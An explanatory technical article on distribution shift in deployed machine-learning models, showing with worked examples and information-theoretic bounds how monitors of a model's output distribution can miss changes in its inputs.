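# Why monitoring a model's output distribution can miss a shift in its inputs

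## Covariate shift and monitors of a model's outputs

A machine-learning model is trained on one set of data and then used on inputs that keep changing. A shop's customers write about different things in December than in June, a hospital buys a new scanner, or people use a chatbot in ways its developers never planned for. A difference between the data of one period and that of another is called *distribution shift*. Operators of deployed models use automatic monitors to detect it, and many of these monitors use only the model's outputs. They compare the overall distribution of recent outputs with that of an earlier, trusted period and raise an alert when the two differ too much. Such a monitor detects some shifts in the inputs but can miss others completely, depending on how the model turns inputs into outputs.

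### Inputs, responses, outputs

Suppose an online shop uses a model to sort customers' emails into three queues: delivery, billing and returns. In an ordinary week, 50% of the emails ask about a late parcel, 30% query an invoice and 20% report damaged goods. These proportions are the *input distribution*, p(x), which gives the frequency of each kind of input x.

The model sends 90% of the late-parcel emails to delivery and 10% to returns. It sends every invoice query to billing. It sends 80% of the damaged-goods emails to returns and 20% to delivery. These percentages make up the *response mapping*, K(ŷ|x), which is the probability that the model gives output ŷ for input x. The hat distinguishes the model's answer from the true answer, y.

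Averaging the responses over all the traffic gives the *output marginal*, the share of emails that lands in each queue:

p(ŷ) = Σₓ p(x) K(ŷ|x)

This comes to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.49 for delivery, 0.30 for billing, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.21 for returns. Someone who knows only these three totals does not know which emails produced them.

Many classifiers are deterministic: the same email always gets the same label, and K contains only zeros and ones. The 90% above would then come from differences among late-parcel emails that the coarse grouping hides. (Strictly, then, K belongs to individual inputs. The example treats the mix of emails within each kind as constant to keep the arithmetic short.)

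Language models usually draw their answers at random, so a single prompt has a distribution of responses. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, estimated a few such distributions by repeating prompts many times. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to name the best music album ever fifty times, each time in a fresh session. At a moderate temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of words, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of the runs and *Abbey Road* in the other 10%. When an opening prompt described the user as American, *Abbey Road* became the most common answer, at 64%. The output distribution changed because the input changed, while the model's mapping from inputs to output distributions stayed the same.

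### What shifts and what stays fixed

Here p refers to the reference period and q to the current one. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs ("covariates" in statistics) changes from p(x) to q(x), while p(y|x), the probability of the true answer given the input, stays the same. Shimodaira (2000) is credited with the concept, which he set out in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He proposed weighting each training example in proportion to q(x)/p(x), so that inputs that have become more common count more in training. In the shop, covariate shift happens before Christmas, when late-parcel emails rise from 50% to 70% of the traffic but still belong in the delivery queue.

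In *label shift*, the frequency of the true classes, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), does not. The standard example, from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), is a model that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. During an outbreak more of the patients are ill, but the X-rays of pneumonia patients look the same as before. The input distribution changes too, since more of the images now come from sick people, and so does p(y|x). For example, if the model's only input is whether the patient coughs, a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in summer and much stronger evidence in an epidemic.

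Under *concept shift*, the correct answer for a given input changes. If the shop decides in March that its delivery team will handle all damage in transit, an email about a broken vase belongs in a different queue than before, even if its wording is the same. Usage in the literature is looser. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the older term "concept drift" as covering either a change in how the data arise or a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

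Real deployments mix these cases. The pure forms are still useful because an analyst without fresh labels can do little without assuming one of them. Lipton and colleagues say that detecting, measuring and correcting a shift is impossible without some constraint on how inputs and answers change together.

### The true answer and the model's answer

All three definitions describe which inputs arrive and what the right answers to them are, and none mentions K. This is easy to miss because people use "output" both for the label a model should give and for the label it does give. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the relation between "inputs and outputs" stays fixed, where the outputs are the true labels. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020)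 refers to "label shift of the model predictions" and then gives the ordinary definition in terms of true labels. Both papers state the mathematics correctly, but a reader who goes by the wording alone could conclude that covariate shift is the special case in which the model keeps responding in the same way.

It is not special in that respect. As long as nobody retrains or replaces the model, K stays fixed under covariate shift, label shift and concept shift alike. Covariate shift adds a second constancy, that of p(y|x). The output marginal in the current period is therefore always

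q(ŷ) = Σₓ q(x) K(ŷ|x)

and the only term in it that can move is q(x). Lipton and colleagues use this in their pneumonia story. The model goes into service in the late summer and for months flags about 0.1% of patients. In a week in January it flags 5%. Since the model is the same, the inputs must have changed, and the doctors can know this before anyone has confirmed a single diagnosis.

A change in a frozen model's outputs proves that its inputs have changed, but steady outputs do not prove steady inputs, because changes in q(x) can cancel in the sum. Under label shift alone, with a good enough classifier, steady outputs do prove steady inputs. Pure concept shift, where q(x) = p(x), leaves the output marginal unchanged because the formula does not contain y. After such a shift, the shop's model would still send broken vases to returns at the usual rate, even though all of those decisions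 would now be wrong.

The assumption that K is frozen is usually safe for a model on the operator's own servers, but less safe for a language model behind another company's interface. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, points out that a provider can change the batching of requests, the numerical precision, the safety filters or the routing without announcing a new version. (Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells audits of such models, but the point does not depend on that.) If x stands for the user's prompt alone, K also depends on the retrieval system and the tools around the model, so a new document index changes K even though the model's weights are the same.

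An operator can check separately whether K has changed by using a *fixed-probe test*, which sends the same inputs at two times and compares the responses. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, includes a simple version that measures the share of requests in a fixed test set for which two consecutive versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a person. It misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose storing the full response distribution for each of a set of prompts and later measuring how far the new distribution is from the stored one. Because the operator chooses the inputs, these tests don't measure what real users are sending, but they can support the claim that K has not changed, which the pneumonia inference needs.

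### How an output monitor works

The operator first decides what to record about each output. For the email router it is the queue. For a model that produces a score, such as a bank's estimate that a customer will default, it is the score or a band of scores, and for a chatbot it might be the length of the reply or a category that a second model assigns to it. The operator then collects a *reference window*, a stretch of outputs from a period in which the system worked acceptably, and at intervals a *current window* of recent outputs. Here are the shop's two windows, with the December figures computed from a mix of 70% late parcels, 20% invoices and 10% damaged goods:

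| Queue | Reference | Current | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.49 | 0.65 | +0.16 |
| Billing | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Returns | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.06 |

The monitor next reduces the two histograms to one number, a *divergence*, which is zero when they are equal and grows as they differ. *Total variation* is the easiest to read:

TV = ½ Σ |q(ŷ) − p(ŷ)| = ½ (0.16 + 0.10 + 0.06) = 0.16

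It ranges from 0 to 1 and has a concrete meaning: 16% of the emails would have to change queue to turn the reference histogram into the current one. *Kullback–Leibler divergence* works with ratios instead of differences:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(ŷ) log [q(ŷ) / p(ŷ)]

In the example it is about 0.05 with natural logarithms. It is not symmetric, so KL(p‖q) is in general a different number, and it becomes infinite if an output turns up now that never occurred in the reference window. Garcia-Lorite and Merino avoid that problem with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average and therefore stays finite. Banks mostly use the *population stability index*:

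PSI = Σ [q(ŷ) − p(ŷ)] ln [q(ŷ) / p(ŷ)]

This equals KL(q‖p) plus KL(p‖q), and for the shop it comes to about 0.106.

When the output is a continuous score, the monitor can instead run a *two-sample test*, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. A sample's cumulative distribution gives, for each value, the share of the sample at or below it.

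The monitor compares whichever number it computes with a threshold, and choosing that threshold is the least settled step. A rule of thumb in credit scoring treats a population stability index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a serious change, which would put the shop's December just inside the middle band. The alternative is to work out how large the index would get through sampling noise alone. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains how to do this by drawing many artificial samples of the current size from the reference proportions, computing the index for each, and using a high percentile of the results as the critical value.

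The two approaches can disagree widely. With three queues and precisely known reference proportions, large-sample theory puts the 5% critical value near 6/m for a window of m emails, which is 0.03 for 200 emails and 0.0003 for 20,000. At the larger size, a significance test would flag differences too small to matter to a shop manager, while the rule of thumb does not account for window size. du Pisanie and colleagues report wide criticism of both approaches and find some merit in each. Klaise and colleagues add that setting thresholds requires knowledge of the application and that it is hard to choose ones that limit false alarms.

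Some monitors update after every output instead of waiting for a window to fill. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* connects these monitors to change-point detection, a branch of statistics concerned with detecting changes quickly while limiting the rate of false alarms. Both use a monitored score, an estimate of its normal behaviour and a rule for raising the alarm.

### Why operators watch the outputs

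The direct way to check whether a model still works is to compare its predictions with the true outcomes, but these are often not yet available. A lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% has to wait until the outcome period ends (twelve months in du Pisanie and colleagues' example) to see whether about five of them default. In medical imaging, someone with the right training has to read the scans, and experts disagree. Online advertising is an exception because the true label, whether the user clicked, arrives almost at once. In most other settings, Klaise and colleagues advise operators to track the statistics of inputs and predictions as a proxy for performance.

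That advice covers inputs as well as outputs, but the main reason to favor outputs is that they are smaller. A modest X-ray image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 numbers, and the pneumonia model reduces them to one. Lipton and colleagues give this as the advantage of testing the distribution of the model's prediction, f(x), rather than that of x. The test then has only one dimension, whereas two-sample tests lose much of their power in high dimensions. One can instead run a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on every input variable. *MAGDiff* (2023), a paper on detecting covariate shift from a network's internal activity, notes that tests built for many dimensions do not necessarily do better than this.

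Outputs are also already available. The shop has to store each email's queue to deliver the email. In the architecture Klaise and colleagues describe, the serving system copies every request and response to a separate stream, where drift detectors can read them without slowing the model down. That stream also includes the inputs, so availability is a weaker reason to monitor outputs in particular than it first appears.

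For these reasons, output monitoring has become common practice. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. They found that "prediction drift", their term for a shift in the output distribution, was among the most frequently monitored properties, along with input drift. Only two of the sources monitor concept drift. They caution that prediction drift can be observed without labels but does not by itself show that performance has worsened. Evidence that monitoring works is thin in general. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and nine evaluate theirs in live production.

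The advice has carried over to language models. In *Evaluation Blindness*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Bajaj (2026) argues that checks on error rates, latency and availability show only that a response came back. Bajaj recommends that operators also track the distribution of output lengths, the similarity of outputs to a stored baseline, and shifts in the output distribution generally. In 19 of the 36 publicly documented incidents that Bajaj cites, no alert fired, and people found the problem through audits, manual reviews or complaints. This is decent evidence that alerts were missing, but much weaker evidence that monitoring the output distribution would help. Only four of the 36 incidents belong to the class that Bajaj calls model drift, for which such monitoring is the main recommendation, and a list of past failures cannot establish that it would have caught them.

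Bajaj's model-drift class also combines two causes: an unannounced update by the provider, which changes K, and a drift in what users send, which changes p(x). In the documented example, an update, developers who used GPT-4 in March 2023 noticed that it followed instructions differently, and by Bajaj's account it took about a week of forum reports to establish this. A fixed-probe test could look for such a change directly. An output monitor can detect a drift in what users send only if the drift still changes the output distribution after passing through K. In the credit literature, du Pisanie and colleagues warn that when one attribute of a bank's customers moves toward lower risk and another toward higher, an analyst who looks only at the average predicted default rate may wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

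## How a change in inputs can cancel out before it reaches the outputs

In the bank's case, two opposite changes in the customers offset each other in an average. The same can happen in any output marginal, because it is also an average over the inputs.

### The condition for an invisible shift

Subtracting the reference marginal from the current one gives

q(ŷ) − p(ŷ) = Σₓ K(ŷ|x) [q(x) − p(x)]

The term in brackets is the change in the share of input x. The formula multiplies each change by the probability that x leads to output ŷ, then adds up the results. In December, the share of late-parcel emails at the shop rose by 0.20, while the shares of invoice queries and damaged-goods emails fell by 0.10 each. The delivery queue's share therefore changed by 0.9 × 0.20 − 0 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16, the figure in the earlier table.

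An *invisible shift* is a change in the input distribution for which this sum is zero for every output. An output monitor cannot detect it with any threshold or any amount of data, because the two output distributions it compares are the same. Any alert during such a shift is a false alarm that coincides with it by chance.

Whether invisible shifts exist depends on K. With m kinds of input and k possible outputs, K is a table with k rows and m columns, where each column holds the response probabilities for one kind of input. Setting the sum to zero for every output gives k linear equations in the m changes q(x) − p(x). The solutions form a space of dimension

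m − rank(K)

where the rank is the largest number of columns that are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The rank cannot exceed the number of rows, so the dimension is at least m − k. (The changes must also add up to zero, since shares always total 1. This costs nothing extra: every column of K sums to 1, so the k equations already imply it.) Shares can't fall below zero either, which limits how far the traffic can move in an invisible direction.

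The shop's router sorts three kinds of email into three queues, and the three columns of K are linearly independent, so the null space of K has dimension zero. Any change in the mix of those three kinds therefore changes at least one queue's share, and someone who knows K can calculate December's mix of 70%, 20% and 10% from its queue shares. This holds only for changes in the mix of these coarse kinds, while the emails within each kind stay the same. If a fourth kind starts to arrive, such as job applications, K has four columns but there are still only three queues, so there must be at least one invisible direction.

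Statisticians call this problem identifiability. The output marginal is a mixture of the response distributions, weighted by the input shares. The weights are identifiable if no other weights produce the same mixture. *Identifiability of Mixtures* (1982) contains the theorem that, for a finite family, the weights are identifiable if and only if the component distributions are linearly independent. *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions* credits this condition to Yakowitz and Spragins (1968).

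### A worked example

A software company might have a support assistant that either answers a query itself or escalates it to a person. The assistant gets routine queries, complex queries and out-of-domain queries, such as requests for legal advice, which the company never built or tested it to handle. Over some months, the out-of-domain share grows from 2% to 50%.

| Kind of query | Probability of an answer | Reference share | Current share | Change in share | Effect on answer rate |
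|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.216 |
| Complex | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.072 |
| Out-of-domain | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.50 | +0.48 | +0.288 |

The effects in the last column add up to zero. The answer rate is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.441 + 0.147 + 0.012 = 0.60 in the reference period and 0.225 + 0.075 + 0.300 = 0.60 in the current period. The escalation rate is 0.40 in both periods. The total variation distance is ½ (0.24 + 0.24 + 0.48) = 0.48 between the two input distributions and zero between the two output distributions.

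This happens because the out-of-domain answer rate, 0.6, is halfway between the other two, 0.9 and 0.3. Two out-of-domain queries produce on average 1.2 answers and 0.8 escalations, the same as one routine query and one complex query together. The out-of-domain column of K is therefore the average of the other two columns, so K has rank 2 and there is one invisible direction, in which out-of-domain queries replace routine and complex ones in equal numbers. Even if they replaced all of the company's routine and complex queries this way, the answer rate would still be 0.60.

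A shift in any other direction changes the answer rate. If the same 48 percentage points had come entirely from routine queries, the rate would have dropped to 0.456, and if they had come entirely from complex ones, it would have risen to 0.744. The calculation does not depend on whether the assistant's answers are correct.

### Three routes to cancellation

In the simplest case, the model does not use the feature that changed. If u is the part of each input that affects the response and v is the part that does not, K(ŷ|u,v) has the same value for every v. v then drops out of the formula, so the output distribution can change only if the distribution of u changes. For example, if the shop's router reads the text of an email but not its attachments, and customers begin to attach photographs without changing what they write, the queue shares do not change.

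In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data with 50,000 samples of three independent variables and a target that depended only on the first two. They then added 1 to every value of the third variable. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a difference in the third variable but not in the model's predictions.

The shift is completely invisible in the outputs only if the model gives the third variable no weight. A regression fitted to a finite sample will usually give an irrelevant variable some small weight by chance, and then a little of the shift reaches the outputs. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, avoids this problem by assuming optimal training. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) makes the looser, and probably more realistic, claim that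 drift in a feature that is unimportant to the model may not lead to drift in its predictions.

The support assistant illustrates a different case, in which the model uses everything that changed, but the effects of the changes cancel out. The preprint by Mougan and colleagues gives an example with continuous variables (Example 4.1). A model adds two features, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the reference data, x₁ is uniform on (0, 1), so all values in that range are equally likely, and x₂ is uniform on (1, 2). In the new data, the ranges are swapped. If U and V are independent and uniform on (0, 1), the old sum is U + (1 + V) and the new one is (1 + U) + V. Both equal 1 + U + V, so the predictions have the same distribution before and after.

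The preprint wrongly describes that distribution as uniform on (0, 3). The sum can't be less than 1, and values near 2 are more likely than values near 1 or 3 because more combinations of the two features produce them. The density is triangular, rising as s − 1 from 1 to 2 and falling as 3 − s from 2 to 3. Three quarters of the predictions lie between 1.5 and 2.5, compared with one third under a uniform distribution on (0, 3). Two later versions, Mougan Navarro's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, and the journal article by Mougan and colleagues, correct the range to (1, 3) but still call the distribution uniform. The sum of independent features like these is not uniform, though it would be if, for example, x₂ always equalled x₁ + 1 in the reference data. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, which requires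 only that the two distributions be the same.

In this example, every old input has x₁ below 1 and x₂ above 1, and every new input has the reverse, so no new input could have occurred in the reference period. The total variation distance between the input distributions is therefore 1, the maximum, but the distance between the output distributions is 0.

The cancellation depends on the model continuing to add the features correctly outside the range of its training data. A linear regression will do that, but a model made of decision trees would not, because a tree treats any x₁ above its training range like the largest x₁ in that range, and any x₂ below the range like the smallest. It would treat all the new inputs as nearly the same point, where the sum is about 2, and its predictions would collapse from a spread between 1 and 3 to practically a single value. An output monitor would detect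 that immediately. Two models that make the same predictions on the old data can therefore differ in whether a shift shows in their outputs.

*A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives a more practical example, simulating changes in several attributes of a lender's applicants. One attribute is the number of credit enquiries, which is divided into six bands. The share of applicants in the fourth band rises from 15% to 50%, which gives a population stability index of about 0.78 by the formula given earlier. The index for the bands of the model's score stays below 0.1, which is stable by the usual rule of thumb. The scores still shift a little, so the change is weakened but not eliminated. It is also unclear how much of the weakening comes from changes offsetting each other, because a change in an attribute with little weight in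 the score would also barely shift the scores.

Cancellation can also happen because many inputs share one output. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose estimated default risk is below 5%. If the typical approved applicant's estimated risk rises from 1% to 4%, the approval rate does not change. Monitoring the risk scores would easily catch this shift, because information is lost only when the score is turned into a decision. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses with a fixed sentence gives the same output whether the request was for a diagnosis or for malware.

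Developers often want a model to give the same output for different inputs. Shanbhag and colleagues describe a camera that feeds a face-detection model and slowly rotates because its hinge is failing. A robust model copes with the tilted images for a while, so the distribution of its predictions stays the same during that time. The operator would like to know about the hinge before the model fails, but the model's robustness keeps the problem from showing in the output statistics. Shanbhag and colleagues suggest that a change in which pixels the model relies on could give an early warning, though they leave this for future work.

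An ignored feature and a shared output both give several inputs identical columns in K. Traffic can move among those inputs in any proportion without changing the output distribution. Compensation involves columns that differ but are linearly dependent, so the changes in traffic cancel out only in the right proportions.

### The summary as a second mapping

An email router's output is a queue, which can be monitored directly. A chatbot's output is text, and no operator can directly compare two distributions over all possible texts. According to Żatuchin, the standard methods in tools for monitoring language models are Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests for continuous metrics and the population stability index for discrete ones. Both require first converting each reply to a number or category, such as its length, a sentiment score or whether it is a refusal.

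This step is a second mapping, and it works on the shift in the same way as the model does. If G(s|ŷ) is the probability that reply ŷ gets the summary value s, then the route from input to monitored value is

M(s|x) = Σ_ŷ G(s|ŷ) K(ŷ|x)

and the monitored distribution changes by Σₓ M(s|x) [q(x) − p(x)]. Any shift that is invisible in the replies is invisible in the summary too. The reverse is false, because the rank of M can be lower than the rank of K and never higher. A histogram of reply lengths with ten bins has at most ten independent columns, however many topics people ask about. An operator who tracks only the average length watches a single number, and with m kinds of input there are at least m − 2 independent ways to change the mix without moving it.

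Suppose a travel company's chatbot gets questions about bookings in spring, and by autumn half of its users ask for help with their tax returns. The change is obvious in the text of the replies, where words like "deduction" go from rare to common. But the operator's software may miss it if it reduces each reply to its length, a sentiment score and whether the model refused. If the model answers both kinds of question in one or two polite paragraphs and refuses neither, all three measures may stay the same.

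When a system takes many steps to finish a task, even its complete final reply is a summary of those steps. Naveed and colleagues note that monitoring only this reply can miss loops, needless calls to other software, or an unsafe action that led to a correct answer.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, two different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last position. The model predicts the next word from this state, so the result might seem to rule out most such cancellation in language models. The proof assumes random starting parameters, smooth components and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared billions of pairs of states in six models and found no two that coincided, and they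 built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the internal states at all positions. A follow-up, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), also assumes that each set of such states belongs to exactly one input.

So the model's internal states preserve the input, but an output monitor doesn't have access to them. It has only a summary of replies, pooled over all users, that the model drew at random from its response distributions. The theorem is also about whether states are different, which doesn't guarantee that the response distributions are linearly independent, as they must be to rule out an invisible shift. The support assistant's three answer probabilities, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, cancel even though they are all different.

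Independence is plausible over complete texts. There are so many possible replies that the bound m − k does not guarantee any invisible directions, and an exact coincidence between long texts would be surprising. An operator with unlimited data and no need for a summary might then detect nearly every shift that affects the replies. Real operators have limited data and need a summary, and once they sort the replies into a few bins, the bound guarantees invisible directions again.

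### What the fixed mapping contributes

It is tempting to blame the cancellation on the fact that the model doesn't change, since all these examples assume a frozen K. The frozen K does something more modest. Suppose the provider replaces K with K′ while the traffic moves from p to q. Then

q(ŷ) − p(ŷ) = Σₓ K′(ŷ|x) [q(x) − p(x)] + Σₓ [K′(ŷ|x) − K(ŷ|x)] p(x)

where q(ŷ) is now the output marginal under the new mapping. The first sum is the effect of the new traffic and the second is the effect of the new model on the old traffic. Freezing K removes the second sum, so the inputs are the only thing left that can move the outputs. It says nothing about whether the first sum is zero.

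A frozen model that copies its input to its output makes every input shift visible in the output distribution, while one that gives the same answer to everything hides them all. The shop's router and the support assistant are both frozen, but only for the assistant can the mix of the three kinds of input considered change without changing the output distribution. Changing the model doesn't prevent cancellation either, because an update that makes an assistant answer more often can offset a change in traffic that makes it answer less often.

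An assumption about the shift itself can rule cancellation out. Under label shift, the inputs within each true class keep their distribution, and the formula holds with classes in place of inputs:

q(ŷ) − p(ŷ) = Σ_y C(ŷ|y) [q(y) − p(y)]

Here C is the classifier's confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each prediction given the true class. C has one column per class, and there may be just two classes, whereas K has one column per possible input. If C is invertible, so that its columns are linearly independent, every label shift changes the outputs. For the pneumonia model, this only requires the model to flag ill and healthy patients at different rates.

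Assuming covariate shift does not rule out this cancellation, because the assumption fixes only p(y|x), which does not appear in the formula for the output distribution. The input distribution q(x) can still change in any way, including ways that leave the output distribution unchanged.

### Whether exact cancellation is a coincidence

The support assistant's numbers may seem contrived. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) considered similar cases in *Failing Loudly*, which compares ways of detecting shift, including some that use a classifier's outputs. They acknowledge that because many inputs map to the same low-dimensional representation, it is "trivial to construct pathological cases" in which the inputs shift but the representation does not. They speculate, however, that such shifts "may be exceedingly unlikely" without an adversary, and they do not offer their method as a defence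 against worst-case attacks.

The geometry suggests that exact compensation is rare. The changes in the assistant's traffic have to add up to zero, so the possible shifts form a plane, and those that leave the outputs unchanged form a single line in that plane. A shift in a random direction would almost never fall exactly on the line. Finer outputs make this even less likely, because a histogram with a hundred bins needs 99 numbers to match, while two outputs need only one.

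The example needs less luck than it seems to, all the same. Suppose that the old users carry on as before and a group of new users simply arrives on top, making up a fraction α of the current traffic. If r(ŷ) is the output marginal for the new group alone, then

q(ŷ) − p(ŷ) = α [r(ŷ) − p(ŷ)]

Adding 96 out-of-domain queries for every 100 in the reference period reduces the shares of routine and complex queries proportionally, to slightly more than half their old values, as in the table. The overall answer rate then stays at 60% only if the assistant also answers the new users' queries at that rate. If it answered them at 70%, the overall rate would rise to about 65%. An exact match would still be a coincidence, but a rate near the old one would not be very surprising, and how near it has to be to go unnoticed depends on how much data the monitor has. Someone who wanted to avoid detection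 could also produce a match deliberately by choosing a suitable mix of queries.

The argument from random directions does not apply to ignored features and shared outputs. It assumes that a shift is equally likely to point in any direction, but real shifts have causes: a hinge fails, a phone maker changes its camera, or a chatbot becomes popular with people who file taxes. If the cause acts on something the model does not respond to, the shift lies in a direction that does not affect the outputs, whatever its size, and no quantities have to balance. Models have many such directions, partly because developers train them to give the same answer under different lighting, phrasing or accents. Coarse summaries of the outputs add more, since a refusal rate, for example, treats all answered questions alike.

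The speculation by Rabanser and colleagues is also easier to accept for the representations they mostly studied, such as 32 numbers per image or a classifier's full list of class probabilities, than for a single rate on a dashboard. Their remark does hold for these other routes in one respect, which is that perfect cancellation is rare there too. Customers who attach photographs probably write somewhat shorter emails, and tax questions probably get slightly longer answers than booking questions. Some trace of the shift then reaches the outputs, but a monitor can detect it only if it is large enough to stand out from sampling noise.

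## How much of an input shift the output distribution loses

The size of that trace has an upper limit, which information theorists call the *data processing inequality*. When two distributions pass through the same mapping, the divergence between them cannot grow. For a monitored model, with D standing for the divergence, this means

D(q(ŷ)‖p(ŷ)) ≤ D(q(x)‖p(x))

so the output distribution never shows a larger shift than the inputs underwent. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, call the result folklore and take their proof from a 1966 paper by Ali and Silvey. For Kullback–Leibler divergence there is also an exact formula for what the mapping removes.

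### Why the divergence cannot grow

The inequality holds for a whole family of measures, the *f-divergences*, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities:

D_f(q‖p) = Σₓ p(x) f(q(x)/p(x))

Here f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. The function t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ½|t − 1| gives total variation, and (t − 1) ln t gives the population stability index. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also belongs to this family.

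The ratio q(x)/p(x) is the factor by which an input has become more common. For the support assistant, it is 0.25/0.49 = 0.51 for routine and for complex queries, and 0.50/0.02 = 25 for out-of-domain ones. The corresponding ratio for an output is an average over the inputs behind it:

q(ŷ)/p(ŷ) = Σₓ p(x|ŷ) [q(x)/p(x)]

where p(x|ŷ) is the share of input x among the reference inputs that received output ŷ. Of the queries that the assistant answered in the reference period, 98% were routine or complex and 2% were out-of-domain. The ratio for answers is therefore 0.98 × 0.51 + 0.02 × 25 = 1, and a twenty-fivefold increase has disappeared into an average. The general proof needs only one more fact, Jensen's inequality: a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Applying this to each output in turn gives the data processing inequality for every f.

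This comparison uses the joint distribution of all the inputs, and most operators monitor less than that. Suppose a loan model approves an application only when two yes/no fields agree. In the reference period the fields always agreed. Now they never do, though each is still "yes" half the time. The approval rate falls from 100% to zero, although neither field's own distribution has changed. An output monitor can therefore detect a shift that a monitor checking each input separately would miss. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is also not an f-divergence, and it can be larger for the outputs than for the inputs if the model does not preserve the order of its input values, though it never exceeds the total variation distance between the input distributions.

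### The exact loss

From here on, D is Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its advantage is that it splits into parts. The probability of an input together with its output is a product, q(x, ŷ) = q(x) q(ŷ|x), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging that sum over the current traffic gives the *chain rule*:

D(q(x, ŷ)‖p(x, ŷ)) = D(q(x)‖p(x)) + Σₓ q(x) D(q(ŷ|x)‖p(ŷ|x))

The left side is the divergence between the two joint distributions of inputs and outputs. On the right are the divergence between the inputs and the average divergence between the responses to the same input. The product can equally well start from the output, as q(ŷ) q(x|ŷ), which gives

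D(q(x, ŷ)‖p(x, ŷ)) = D(q(ŷ)‖p(ŷ)) + Σ_ŷ q(ŷ) D(q(x|ŷ)‖p(x|ŷ))

While K is frozen, q(ŷ|x) and p(ŷ|x) are both K(ŷ|x), so the last term of the first version is zero and the joint divergence equals the input divergence. Setting the two versions equal leaves

D(q(x)‖p(x)) − D(q(ŷ)‖p(ŷ)) = Σ_ŷ q(ŷ) D(q(x|ŷ)‖p(x|ŷ))

The right side can't be negative, which proves the data processing inequality a second time. *Information measures*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, proves it the same way. The right side is also the loss, which is the average divergence between the old and new inputs that produce the same output.

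For the assistant, the input divergence is

2 × 0.25 ln(0.25/0.49) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.02) = −0.34 + 1.61 = 1.27

in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The output divergence is zero, so the loss should also be 1.27. To check, one can sort the queries by what the assistant did with them:

| Group of queries | Routine | Complex | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, reference | 73.5% | 24.5% | 2% |
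| Answered, current | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Escalated, reference | 12.25% | 85.75% | 2% |
| Escalated, current | 6.25% | 43.75% | 50% |

In both groups, the routine and complex shares fall to 0.51 times their original values, while the out-of-domain share grows from 2% to 50%. The divergence within each group is again 1.27 nats, so the weighted average, 0.6 × 1.27 + 0.4 × 1.27, is also 1.27 nats. The whole shift is within the two groups, so a monitor that only counts the queries in each group cannot detect it.

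The divergence D(q(x)‖p(x)), measured in nats, is the average amount by which one current query raises the natural logarithm of the odds that the traffic now follows q rather than p. Ten queries of known kind raise it by about 12.7 on average, which multiplies the odds by roughly 300,000. Observing only the outputs doesn't change the odds, however many there are.

Even when a shift shows in the outputs, its divergence is usually smaller there than in the inputs. At the shop, any change in the mix of the three kinds of email changes the queue shares, but the December shift still has an input divergence of 0.085 nats and an output divergence of only 0.052, a loss of about 39%. More than half of the loss comes from the returns queue, although it holds only 15% of December's emails. Late-parcel emails grow from 24% of that queue to 47%, which the queue's total does not show. The new mix can still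 be worked out from the queue shares, but each email's queue is less informative than the email itself.

The subtraction also requires a finite input divergence. If users start sending something that had probability zero in the reference period, D(q(x)‖p(x)) is infinite. In the example by Mougan and colleagues, two features swap their ranges, which makes the input divergence infinite while the output divergence is zero. The inequality still holds, but the amount lost is no longer useful, and total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence describes such a shift better.

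### When nothing is lost

The loss is zero only if each output that still occurs comes from the same mix of inputs as before, meaning q(x|ŷ) = p(x|ŷ). Writing out both sides in terms of K and cancelling it shows that q(x)/p(x) must be the same for all inputs that can produce the same output.

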